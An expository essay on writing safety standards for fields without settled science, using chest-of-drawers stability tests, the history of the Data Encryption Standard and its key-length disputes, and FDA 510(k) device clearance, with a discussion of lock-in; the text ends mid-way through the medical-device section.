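# Setting technical safety standards for a field without a settled science

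## What a safety standard needs from science, and how a criterion becomes locked in

A technical safety standard sets out what a product must be or do, or what its maker must do, to prevent harm to people. Such standards cover lifts, toys, electrical plugs, pressure vessels and thousands of other things. Committees of engineers, companies, officials and consumer groups write most of them within standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Regulators often build on these standards.

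A standards committee usually starts from measurements that specialists already trust, but sometimes it can't. Governments wanted criteria for encryption in the 1970s, for medical devices from 1976 and for secure computers in the 1980s, before anyone knew well how to measure safety in those fields. Standards bodies are now writing criteria for artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same position. A criterion is what a standard requires or measures, together with any pass mark. One written early may be wrong. It may also be subject to what economists call lock-in, where laws, factories and laboratories come to depend on a criterion and it can stay in force long after people know of better ones, because changing it is too expensive.

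### From proposal to publication

The joint drafting rules of ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2021) define a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. A note to the definition adds that standards "should" be based on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". The rules use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so the note does not forbid a committee to write a standard before the science is settled.

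The details of the procedure changed on 5 October 2026, when ISO/IEC (2026) replaced separate rules with a single set (ISO, 2026). A project starts with a proposal, often from a national standards body. Two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote must approve it, and at least four or five of them must commit experts. Those experts write a working draft, and the committee circulates it for comment until the chair judges that there is consensus. All national bodies then have twelve weeks to vote on an enquiry draft. If the text still needs technical changes, a final draft normally goes out for a further six-week vote. At either vote, the draft needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative.

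Consensus in this system means general agreement without sustained opposition, on substantial issues, from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and the committee's leadership alone decides whether opposition counts as sustained. This procedure establishes that the parties agree on a test, but whether the test measures anything worth measuring depends on what the experts knew at the time.

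ISO/IEC offer interim options for subjects that are not ready for a full standard. A committee can study an emerging technology as a preliminary work item for up to 24 months. It can publish a Technical Specification while a subject is still developing, or a Publicly Available Specification to meet an urgent need. Committees are also under pressure to finish, because the central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of a year for a full standard.

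The rules on how long documents last are more lopsided. A Publicly Available Specification lasts at most six years, after which the committee must convert it or withdraw it. A full International Standard has no maximum lifetime. Under maintenance rules that apply from May 2027, its first edition must have a review date no more than five years away. Each time the committee confirms the text, it may set the next review date up to 12 years ahead, and there is no limit on how many times it can do this.

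### Five kinds of standard for one chest of drawers

Standards differ in what they specify, and a chest of drawers illustrates the differences. A chest can fall on a small child who climbs its open drawers. In *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2022), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) counted 199 reported deaths of children, and Hoehn-Saric (2022), in *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric on Vote to Issue a Final Rule*, put the toll at nearly 200 over twenty years.

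A design standard prescribes how to build a product. ISO/IEC give the example of a table that must have four wooden legs. ASTM International's F2057, the American standard for chests of drawers, has a rule of this type for its warning label. CPSC's guidance page *Clothing Storage Units* lists the label's set wording and specific pictograms.

A performance standard sets a required result and lets the maker decide how to build the product. The 2023 edition of F2057 does this with three stability tests, which CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023) describes. In one, the tester opens every door and drawer, adding simulated clothing at 8.5 pounds per cubic foot if half or more of the storage volume is extended. The chest must stay upright. In another, the tester pulls horizontally with a force of 10 pounds at a handhold no higher than 56 inches, building the force over at least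 five seconds and holding it for at least ten. In the last, the tester puts 60 pounds on the edge of an open drawer while a block 0.43 inches thick tilts the chest forward, as a carpet would.

A process standard governs how an organisation works. It might require a furniture factory to assess the tip-over risk of each new model, log complaints and keep records. A factory could comply fully with such a standard and still sell a chest of drawers that tips over. The best-known process standard is ISO 9001, on quality management.

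Vocabulary standards fix what words mean, and definitions can also determine which products a safety standard covers. ASTM's F2057 covers only chests at least 27 inches high and 30 pounds in weight, with at least 3.2 cubic feet of enclosed storage, while CPSC's 2022 rule started at about 1.3 cubic feet. ASTM took the 3.2 figure from the smallest chest of that height known to have killed someone. The definition alone excludes smaller chests, some of which had been involved in non-fatal accidents.

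A test-method standard describes how to measure a property but doesn't set the result a product must achieve. ISO 7170, the international standard for testing storage furniture, suggests loads and forces in an annex but sets no pass mark for strength, durability or stability (ISO, 2021). Two laboratories can therefore follow it exactly and get the same results without establishing whether a chest of drawers is safe.

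ISO and IEC tell committees to prefer performance requirements whenever possible, because these leave engineers free to find new solutions. They also insist that every requirement be objectively verifiable. This rules out phrases like "sufficiently strong", and a committee may not specify a product's lifetime if no known test can check it in a reasonably short time. When a field has no good test for an important property, the committee has to leave that property out or write requirements for something it can check, such as a material or the maker's paperwork. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, notes that auditors can verify a process more easily than an outcome, but firms may reduce it to ticking boxes. Outcome targets leave room for invention but can be hard to audit and easy to game.

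### How a voluntary document gains force

None of these documents binds anyone by itself. Companies adopt some standards voluntarily because doing so helps them sell their products, as with a plug that fits the socket. But standards against harm usually need pressure from regulation, reputation or commerce, as Roberts and Ziosi point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*

A criterion is locked in most strongly when a law refers to it. In December 2022 the US Congress passed the STURDY Act, which told CPSC to adopt a voluntary standard for chests of drawers if a suitable one appeared within 60 days. ASTM, a private body, published its new edition in February 2023. In April the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to make that edition a federal requirement for chests manufactured after 1 September 2023, and they shelved CPSC's own rule of the previous November before it had taken effect. The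 link is looser in the European Union, where a product that follows a standard cited by the EU is presumed to comply with the law, but the maker may show compliance some other way.

Buyers can have a similar effect without a statute. Roberts and Ziosi describe how large firms at the end of a supply chain demand certification from their suppliers, who then change their practices. Certification is a form of conformity assessment, which means checking a product or organisation against a standard. Sellers like it because it gives them something to show customers. Public procurement has the same effect when a government department writes a standard into its tenders.

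Insurers also have an interest in safety standards because they pay for fire damage. In the United States, fire underwriters backed the Chicago laboratory that began testing electrical goods in 1894 and became Underwriters Laboratories. Courts give manufacturers another reason to comply, because a judge or jury deciding whether a manufacturer took reasonable care will often consider the standard of the trade. Meeting that standard does not guarantee winning, however. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radio receivers aboard, although most of their competitors had not fitted them either.

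World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base their technical regulations on existing international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. In all of these cases, people outside the committee give the standard its force, and they seldom re-examine the measurements behind it.

### Four things a sound criterion needs

A sound safety criterion needs an agreed property to measure, a test that measures it, results that different laboratories can reproduce, and a pass mark tied to harm. For chests of drawers, all four now exist to some degree, though some are further developed than others.

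The property is easy to state. A chest of drawers should not tip over when a child up to 72 months old uses it in the ways children do. Manufacturers, parents' groups and regulators could argue about the details and still mean the same thing by "tip over". Where people mean different things by "safe" or "secure", careful testing cannot settle whether a product is either.

The test must then measure that property. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures construct validity. The 2019 edition of F2057 fell short on this. According to a trade-press report, Home News Now's *CPSC*, the regulator judged that edition inadequate because it did not account for several drawers being open and full at once, for carpet, or for the dynamic force of a child's movements. A chest could therefore pass the test and still tip over in a home. To address this, the 2022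 statute required tests that simulate real use and listed those same conditions.

Reproducibility means that a second laboratory, testing the same chest, gets the same answer. CPSC's staff thought the Commission could accept the new tests as reproducible because the standard specifies the steps, apparatus, loads and tolerances. That inference is fair for a test that puts a weight on a drawer edge, but it would be much weaker for a test whose result depended on the tester's skill or on which of a million possible inputs the tester tried. An interlaboratory trial, in which several laboratories test the same item and compare results, gives better evidence. ISO/IEC allow for these trials by not counting the time a committee spends on one towards the 36-month limit.

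The pass mark has to correspond to harm, and the standard for chests of drawers does this better in one test than in another. The drawer test uses 60 pounds, roughly the weight of a six-year-old at the 95th percentile, so it allows for nearly every child the law means to protect. The horizontal pull test uses 10 pounds, but CPSC's staff cited a study that put the pulling strength of children aged two to five at anywhere from 6.14 to 26 pounds. A strong child can therefore pull more than twice as hard as the test does. The staff still concluded that the Commission could accept the test, and parents' and consumer groups urged adoption of the whole standard. One commissioner, Richard Trumka, called the decision to adopt it a grave error that increased children's risk of death.

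For the purpose of writing safety standards, a field's science is unsettled when it lacks one or more of these four things. A complete theory is not required, and furniture makers have never had one. A field can also be partly settled. It may have a precise and repeatable test of the wrong property, or a good test but no knowledge of where to set the pass mark. By this definition, even the science of chests of drawers was unsettled in 2019. The gap closed because investigators could count the deaths and see how the chests had fallen.

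### How a criterion becomes locked in

Equipment already in use is the most visible obstacle to change. CPSC estimated that Americans owned about 230 million chests and similar units in 2021, bought about 20.6 million that year, and kept them for an average of 15 years. Even if every new unit took the place of an old one, replacing the stock at that pace would take eleven years. The new standard covers only new furniture, so units built to the old criterion will remain in children's bedrooms well into the 2030s.

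A criterion is even harder to change once the law refers to it. Under the general US statute on product safety, CPSC may not write its own rule where industry has adopted and implemented a voluntary standard, unless it finds that the standard would not adequately reduce the risk or that too few firms are likely to comply. It must also find that its rule is the least burdensome one that would adequately reduce the risk. For chests, STURDY lets CPSC add requirements to the adopted standard only after December 2027. Once a federal standard is in force, no state may impose a different requirement for the same risk without an exemption, so states can't freely try out better tests.

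A criterion also becomes harder to change when people make a living from it. An accredited laboratory must test chests designed for children. In 2023 CPSC found the ASTM tests similar enough to those in its own shelved rule that laboratories could keep their existing approvals. A test that needed different apparatus or skills would have been harder to adopt, because laboratories would have had to requalify and certifiers to rewrite their services. Staff training has the same effect on a smaller scale. Designers learn which proportions pass, inspectors learn what a failure looks like, and a new criterion makes part of that knowledge useless.

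The best-known account of lock-in centres on trained staff. The economic historian Paul David argued in "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985) that the standard typewriter keyboard survived because typists had learned it, employers bought the machines their typists knew, and the next typists learned what employers had bought. Hardly anyone switched to the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936, even though, in US Navy experiments David cited, its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

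W. Brian Arthur gave the idea a mathematical form in "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Some buyers naturally prefer A and others B, but everyone also gains from choosing what earlier buyers chose. Suppose a buyer who prefers A values it at *a* and B at *b*, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds *r* to its worth. With *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> earlier adopters, this buyer will choose B once

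*b* + *r* *n*<sub>B</sub> > *a* + *r* *n*<sub>A</sub>, that is, once *n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub> > (*a* − *b*)/*r*.

If the natural preference is worth 10 and each adopter adds 0.1, the threshold is a lead of 100. Once B's lead passes that threshold, every new buyer chooses B regardless of taste, and the lead can only grow. The same threshold applies to A. The lead moves at random until it crosses one of the two thresholds, so one technology is certain to win, but the order in which buyers arrive determines which. The winner may not be the technology that would have served buyers better in the long run. The same reasoning applies to a safety criterion if we treat laboratories, suppliers and statutes as the adopters, since each makes it more convenient for the next to use the same test.

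Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked the keyboard story in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). They found that the Navy experiments were poorly controlled and that Dvorak himself was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies at the time. In a 1956 test for the US General Services Administration, typists gained more from extra practice on the old keyboard than from retraining on the new one. If Dvorak's layout was barely better, its failure needs no special explanation. They also argued that serious lock-in should be rare, because when a better technology is worth the cost of switching, somebody can profit by organising the switch.

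The objection is right about the facts, and the keyboard is poor evidence of lock-in. It does not refute Arthur's model, but the model shows only that lock-in can happen, not how often it does. The general point is weaker for safety criteria than for typewriters. An office that preferred Dvorak's keyboard could simply buy one, whereas a manufacturer whose criterion is written into a statute must keep meeting it even after adopting a better one. The profit motive for change is also weaker, because much of the harm from a bad stability test falls on children and little of it on the firms best placed to change the test. Still, Liebowitz and Margolis are right about the burden of proof. An old criterion may survive because it is good enough, so anyone who calls it locked in has to show that people knew of a better one and that the cost of switching kept them from adopting it.

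The chest of drawers seems like a mild case, since it has no software and anyone can understand the hazard. CPSC's staff reviewed the adequacy of the voluntary standards in 2016 and the Commission opened a rulemaking in 2017, but it took until 2023, and an act of Congress, to make better tests compulsory.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, control is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harmful effects to say what to control. By the time the effects are plain, the technology has become part of the economy, and control is slow and expensive. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse while the effects remain poorly understood, and people still disagree over whether that means standardising early or late. The dilemma is harder for safety criteria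 than it first looks, because the widespread use that reveals the harm is often also what makes control expensive. For example, the accident records behind today's stability tests for chests of drawers exist because millions of families already owned them.

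## The Data Encryption Standard, 1973 to 2023

Encryption uses a set of rules, called a cipher, to scramble a message so that only someone with a secret number, the key, can read it. In the early 1970s governments kept the best ciphers secret, while US agencies and companies were beginning to send personal records and payments between computers over lines that a thief could tap. In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the federal agency renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, publicly asked for a cipher that it could make a standard for unclassified data.

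### A standard for a field of fifty people

According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), NBS had two reasons to act. The Brooks Act of 1965 had made it responsible for federal computer standards, and the movement that led to the Privacy Act of 1974 wanted the government to keep its files on citizens confidential.

NBS had few people to ask. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) reprints a background paper in which NBS counted fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the National Security Agency (NSA), about 35 of them in universities. An informal search found four or five colleges with courses on the subject, some elementary textbooks and no professional society. Almost all the government's expertise was in the NSA, which makes the government's codes and breaks those of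 other countries.

The first call produced no cipher that met NBS's requirements. NBS repeated it in August 1974, and IBM submitted one. A bank had asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that a thief on the line could find the message that authorised a payment and resend it until the machine was empty. NBS asked the NSA to evaluate IBM's cipher, published it for comment in March 1975 and held two workshops on it in August and September 1976. On 15 January 1977 it issued the cipher as Federal Information Processing Standard 46 (FIPS 46). Federal agencies that chose to encrypt unclassified data had to use it unless they obtained a waiver, and anyone else was free to adopt it.

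### How the cipher works

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) turns 64 bits of message, or eight characters, into 64 bits of ciphertext. The key also has 64 bits, but eight of them serve only to detect errors, so 56 affect the result. The cipher shuffles the block, splits it into two 32-bit halves, *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub>, and then runs 16 rounds. Each round makes a new half out of the previous two:

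*m*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *m*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ⊕ *f*(*k*<sub>*i*</sub>, *m*<sub>*i*</sub>), for *i* = 1 to 16.

The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. Each round uses a different selection *k*<sub>*i*</sub> of 48 of the 56 key bits. After the last round, the cipher reverses the initial shuffle. Applying ⊕ twice with the same string restores the original, so anyone with the key can run the rounds backwards, whatever the function *f* is.

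The security depends on *f*. It stretches the 32 bits of *m*<sub>*i*</sub> to 48 by repeating some of them, combines them with the 48 key bits, and cuts the result into eight groups of six. Each group goes to its own substitution table, called an S-box, which replaces the six bits with four. Suppose the first table receives 011011. The outer bits, 0 and 1, select row 1, and the inner bits, 1101, select column 13, counting from zero. The entry there is 5, so the output is 0101. The eight tables produce 32 bits, which *f* shuffles before the next step.

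The strength of DES depends on the numbers in its S-boxes, eight small tables that are the only nonlinear part of the cipher. If the S-boxes were linear, every bit of ciphertext would be a sum of message bits and key bits, and an attacker with a few matching messages and ciphertexts could solve for the key with algebra.

### What NBS could test

NBS described DES as a design standard because it prescribes the calculation exactly. NBS set up a service to test whether chips performed that calculation correctly, but a chip could pass even if the cipher itself was weak.

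According to Branstad and colleagues, NBS set two conditions for a strong cipher. Nobody should know an easier way to find the key than trying every possible key, and trying every key should cost too much relative to the value of the data. No test can confirm the first condition, although an attack can refute it. IBM had spent 17 person-years looking for short cuts without finding any, and the participants in the September workshop found none either. Their chairman, Julian Bigelow, said there was no way to prove that the cipher could not be broken analytically. Applying the second condition meant setting a minimum key length, which required forecasting the price of computers.

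### The dispute over 56 bits

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University thought the security threshold was too low. In the foreword to *Cracking DES* (1998), Diffie recalls first estimating that a machine to find a DES key in a week would cost $650 million. By the time they published "Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard" in June 1977, they had lowered the estimate to $20 million for a machine that would take one day.

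Diffie had already presented the design at the August 1976 workshop described in Meissner's *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976). The design used a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond. A 56-bit key has 2<sup>56</sup> possible values, about 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, so the machine would need 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours, to try them all. On average it would find the key after 10 hours. Diffie and Hellman put the cost per key at about $5,000 and expected it to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years. They wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits.

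The engineers at the workshop were sceptical. Some existing or forthcoming chips were fast enough, some dense enough and some cheap enough, but none were all three. The group estimated that a million-chip machine would cost $72 million and be finished in 1990, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success. Manufacturers also warned that a longer key would delay the first DES chips by a year or two. Diffie replied that only about a fifth of the circuitry depended on the key.

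At the September workshop, the mathematics group decided that a 48-bit key would have been unacceptable and a 56-bit key was acceptable. It thought 64 bits would have been better but not worth a delay, though some members vigorously disagreed. Herbert Bright, whose company was already selling encryption software, offered reassurance: "A standard is not immutable and can always be changed later."

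Hellman told the same meeting that the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years. Each extra key bit doubles the search, so at that rate it keeps the key safe for about 18 months longer. Eight more bits, making a 64-bit key, would have added 12 years, and the 72 more needed for a 128-bit key would have added over a century. The people who would have settled for 64 bits wanted to postpone the key's replacement, whereas Diffie and Hellman wanted a key that nobody would have to replace because of faster computers.

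Diffie and Hellman's forecast held up well. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) gives a design, first presented in 1993, for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. If cost scales with speed, a machine with their 10-hour average would have cost around $350,000. They had predicted $200,000 for the mid-1980s, so their price was roughly right but their date was several years too early. The workshop's figure of $72 million for 1990 was about 200 times the price that Wiener's design implied three years later.

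### The secret tables and the Senate inquiry

The other dispute was about the S-boxes. NBS required that a cipher's protection come only from the secrecy of the key, and it published DES in full. But neither IBM nor the government would say how IBM had chosen the numbers in these tables. Lexar, a company considering using the cipher, analysed the numbers, found patterns and feared that these concealed a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let those who knew of it read messages.

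Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's design work, told the September workshop that the patterns made the cipher stronger. He said IBM had unknowingly used classified design principles, and that the NSA had asked it not to reveal them. Robert Morris of Bell Labs accepted that carefully chosen tables were better than random ones, but the secrecy still shocked him. Hellman said he had information that the NSA had set the key size. NBS answered in the workshop report that a standard could rest on undisclosed criteria so long as it was useful, explicit enough to build from and equally open to all manufacturers. These conditions addressed whether companies could make compatible chips and compete fairly, but users had to trust the people who had seen the criteria to know whether the chips were safe.

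Diffie had noticed in 1974 that the NSA was in an awkward position. It would not want a public cipher that it couldn't read, but it would be badly embarrassed if it endorsed a weak one and people found out.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the affair from late 1977, using interviews and more than 200 pages of documents, and published a short summary in April 1978. It concluded that IBM had designed the cipher and that the NSA had not tampered with it. It also reported that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had indirectly helped develop the S-box structure. So Hellman was right that the NSA had influenced the key length, though the committee did not share his view of its motives. The committee declined to settle the scientific argument, but said the overwhelming majority of scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate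 for at least five to ten years. The full study remained classified, so critics could not check the reasoning.

### What the designers had known

The first attack on the full cipher that needed fewer steps than trying every key came from two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed differential cryptanalysis from 1988 onwards. The attacker gets the machine that holds the secret key to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits. Within a round, both messages meet the same key bits, and these cancel out:

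(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing the key. For a given input difference, some output differences are more common than others. The attacker can work out key bits by following a likely chain of differences through the rounds and looking for ciphertexts that fit it.

Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, explains how well DES resists this. The best chain for the attacker disturbs three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and none in the rounds between. For the chain to continue, the three outputs must show no difference at all, and the chance of that is

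7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234.

Biham and Shamir needed the chain to hold for 12 rounds, six of which disturb the tables. The chance of that is 1 in 234<sup>6</sup>, or 1 in 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup>, which matches their estimate of how many chosen messages the attack requires. That is well below the 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> keys in a full search, but the attack's practical advantage is smaller because the victim's machine would have to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of the attacker's text, while a key search runs on the attacker's own equipment.

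In the same 1994 article, Coppersmith revealed that this resistance was deliberate. IBM's team had known about the technique by 1974 and called it the "T attack". Among other rules, they required that for any input difference, no more than eight of the 32 possible input pairs should produce the same output difference, so each disturbed table multiplies the chain's probability by at most a quarter. After talks with the NSA, they kept the technique secret because it worked against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries by publishing it. The 1974 date rests on Coppersmith's word, and he acknowledges his strong opinions about DES. But anyone can check the published tables against his list of criteria, and Biham and Shamir had independently measured the cipher's resistance.

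The designers had not foreseen linear cryptanalysis, which the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui found in 1993. It looks for sums of message, ciphertext and key bits that are even in slightly more or less than half of cases. It needs roughly a tenth as much text as the differential attack and works with any text the attacker knows. One of IBM's rules gave partial protection by stopping any single output bit of an S-box from being too close to a linear function of the inputs. A stronger rule covering combinations of output bits would have helped more, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had not used it. Even so, he judged that collecting the text was much harder than searching for the key.

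The critics were wrong to suspect the tables, but they had no way to find that out in 1976. The secrecy also harmed others. The Japanese telephone company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s, and outside researchers broke versions of it with the same kind of methods that IBM had guarded against a decade earlier.

### A cipher for researchers to attack

NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective that William Burr prepared around 2000, credits DES with starting the non-military study of ciphers. An "astonishing share" of the open research in the 1970s and 1980s dealt with DES, and by 2000 there were university programmes, companies and many working cryptanalysts where NBS had once counted fewer than 50 researchers. Burr was assessing his own agency's work, and other things, such as the spread of computer networks, would have drawn people to the subject anyway. But Diffie,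 one of the standard's main opponents, gives similar evidence. He began thinking about trap-door ciphers when a colleague told him in 1974 that IBM's cipher was about to become a national standard, and this led him towards public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

Publishing the cipher also made it more trustworthy. Burr contrasts it with the secret ciphers in digital mobile phones and video disc players, which outsiders reconstructed or obtained through leaks and then broke after the products were in wide use. Each year of failed attacks on DES gave users more reason to believe that no short cut existed, although cheaper computing was also making it easier to break the cipher by trying every key.

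### Searching for the key

RSA Data Security, an American encryption company, offered a prize in 1997 for cracking a message encrypted with DES. Volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet won it in five months, and a second contest in early 1998 took 39 days. Diffie thought such networks were fine for contests but useless for spying, because a spy needs to work unobserved on private equipment.

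The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, then built such equipment. Its machine had more than 37,000 search units on custom chips. EFF gave its speed as over 88 billion keys a second, while the designers' account, which Rambus hosts, says over 92 billion. At 90 billion, the time to try every key is

2<sup>56</sup> ÷ (9 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

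The average search takes half that time, about 4.6 days. In July 1998 the machine found the key to a contest message in 56 hours, after trying about 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> keys, a quarter of the total. The message read, "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys." Six months later, the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together reached 245 billion keys a second and found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999).

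The project cost less than $250,000, most of it for research and design that anyone building a copy would not have to repeat. The same machine would have taken more than three years on average to find a 64-bit key.

### Five reviews

When NBS issued DES, it promised to review the standard within five years. It renewed the standard in 1983 and 1988. The National Bureau of Standards' *Data Encryption Standard* (1988) contained only editorial changes and still described finding a key by search as "extremely unlikely in typical threat environments". NIST renewed the standard in December 1993 and October 1999. According to Burr, the planned lifetime had been 15 years, which would have ended in 1992.

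The first two renewals are easy to defend. In 1981 the engineer Robert Jueneman predicted that by 1985 half a million dollars would buy a machine that found a key every hour, but even Wiener's 1993 design fell short of that. The 1993 renewal is much harder to defend, because the standard's planned lifetime had already run out and Wiener had presented a detailed design using ordinary production methods months earlier. By the 1999 renewal, EFF had broken the cipher in public. The renewed standard, NIST's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999), added a stronger variant called Triple DES and kept single DES only for older systems. In 2004 NIST found that DES was no longer strong enough for federal information, and it withdrew the standard on 19 May 2005, nearly seven years after EFF's demonstration.

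Lock-in seems to explain much of the delay. Diffie and Hellman had asked for a longer key in 1976, and Burr says that NBS and Tuchman knew then that running DES three times would lengthen the effective key. Switching was expensive because DES was so widely used. The American National Standards Institute adopted it in 1981, a family of banking standards followed, and around 2000 the American financial industry still depended on it almost entirely. Changing the cipher could also mean replacing equipment, because in 1988 federal rules still required agencies to run DES in dedicated hardware unless they had a waiver. Diffie predicted in 1998 that because of this investment people would go on using DES "whatever its shortcomings". Some users may also have reasonably judged that nobody would spend $1 million to read their messages.

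The design of DES made its reviews less useful than they could have been. The key was fixed at 56 bits, so reviewers who had full confidence in the cipher's tables but not in its key length could not simply increase that length. They had to renew the cipher, replace it or find a way to build on it.

### Triple DES

Triple DES runs the DES cipher three times. The sender encrypts each block with one key, decrypts the result with a second key, and encrypts again with either the first key or a third. The middle step is decryption so that a bank, for example, could install new equipment that still worked with the old. If all the keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and leave ordinary DES.

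Two passes would have taken less computation, but Diffie and Hellman showed in 1977 that they would not double the effective key length, contrary to what several people at the September 1976 workshop had believed. An attacker who has a message and its ciphertext can encrypt the message under all 2<sup>56</sup> possible first keys, decrypt the ciphertext under all 2<sup>56</sup> possible second keys, and look for matching results. This takes about 2<sup>57</sup> operations, only twice the work of breaking single DES, although it needs an enormous amount of storage. The same attack reduces the effective key length of three-key Triple DES from a nominal 168 bits to about 112, which is still far too long for an exhaustive search.

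Triple DES takes three times as much computation as DES and keeps its 64-bit block. Once someone has encrypted about 2<sup>32</sup> blocks (34 gigabytes) under one key, two of the encrypted blocks are quite likely to match by chance. In the most common way of chaining blocks together, such a match reveals the difference between two blocks of the original text. Hardly anyone encrypted that much data under one key in 1977, but in 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent, researchers in France, used such matches to recover login data from encrypted web connections.

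When NIST withdrew DES in 2005, it encouraged agencies to move to the Advanced Encryption Standard, which it had approved in 2001, but it still allowed Triple DES for some applications. In 2017 it limited users to 2<sup>20</sup> blocks, or about eight megabytes, under one set of keys, and it later ruled out Triple DES for new encryption after the end of 2023. Agencies may still use it to decrypt old data. Around 2000, Burr had cited an estimate that a 112-bit key should be secure until about 2050. Nobody has shown that estimate to be wrong, but Triple DES became obsolete well before then because of the block size that IBM and NBS fixed in the 1970s.

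## Medical devices since 1976: comparison with older devices, and rules for the maker's process

The Dalkon Shield was a contraceptive device that doctors placed in the womb. The A.H. Robins Company began selling it in 1971, and at its peak about 2.2 million women in the United States used it. Its tail string was made of many fine filaments that could carry bacteria into the womb, and some users developed severe infections. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) persuaded Robins to suspend American sales in 1974. The FDA had not reviewed the device before it went on sale, because the law required makers to submit evidence for new drugs but not for most devices.

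Congress changed this with the Medical Device Amendments, which took effect on 28 May 1976. While NBS was choosing a single cipher in those years, the FDA now had to regulate devices from toothbrushes to pacemakers, and no single test could show that all of them were safe.

### Three classes of risk

The law sorts types of device into three classes, described in the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review that the FDA commissioned. Class I is for devices, such as toothbrushes, for which general rules on registration, labelling and good manufacturing practice are enough. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, need more than these rules, and Congress expected the FDA to write performance standards for them. Class III is for devices that sustain life or pose a potentially unreasonable risk, and for which nobody knows enough to write adequate controls.

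Class III is therefore partly a legal category for devices whose science is unsettled. Since there is no sound general criterion for these devices, the maker of each one has to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, normally with clinical data. This procedure is called premarket approval (PMA).

The plan for Class II largely failed. By 2011 the FDA had not issued performance standards or other special controls for the vast majority of Class II device types. Section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers to notify the FDA at least 90 days before they sell a new device, so that the FDA can check which class it belongs in. A device that was "substantially equivalent" to one sold before the Amendments joined the same class and could be sold on the same terms. This was fair to companies, because a firm that copied an old syringe did not face harder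 rules than the firm that made the original. But without performance standards, this comparison became the main test for Class II devices, although Congress had not designed it to measure safety.

Around 2011, about a third of the devices entering the American market went through 510(k), about 1 per cent had premarket approval, and the other 67 per cent were exempt from review before sale. So nearly every device that the FDA reviewed before sale went through 510(k).

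### How a maker shows equivalence

The maker first chooses a predicate device, an older device legally on the market. Since 1990 the law has also accepted predicates that entered the market after 1976, including those that entered through 510(k) themselves.

FDA reviewers then check whether the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. A device with a different intended use is not equivalent. If the use is the same, the reviewers compare materials, design, energy source and other features. If they find no significant change, the device is equivalent and the maker may sell it. Otherwise, the maker must show that the device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness from the predicate. The FDA may then request clinical data, but since 1997 it has had to limit itself to the "least burdensome" evidence.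 Many applications rely on bench tests and written descriptions. A device that fails the comparison automatically falls into Class III, and its maker must seek premarket approval or ask the FDA to reclassify it.

Few devices fail the comparison with older devices. According to the Institute of Medicine, about 15 per cent of the Class II and III applications that the FDA decided from 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and the FDA found about 99.5 per cent of these equivalent to an older device. The second figure leaves out applications that never reached a decision, so it may overstate how easy the process is.

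A finding of equivalence means only that the new device is as safe and effective as its predicate, and both the FDA and the Supreme Court read the law this way. Nobody had measured how safe the oldest predicates were. After 1976, advisory panels considered the risks of each type of device to classify it, but neither they nor the FDA assessed the clinical safety of individual products.

The other weakness is that small differences add up along a chain of comparisons. Suppose that each new device can have a failure rate up to a fraction *e* higher than its predicate's before reviewers notice. If the first device fails at a rate *r*<sub>0</sub>, then after *n* generations the rate can reach

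*r*<sub>*n*</sub> = *r*<sub>0</sub> (1 + *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

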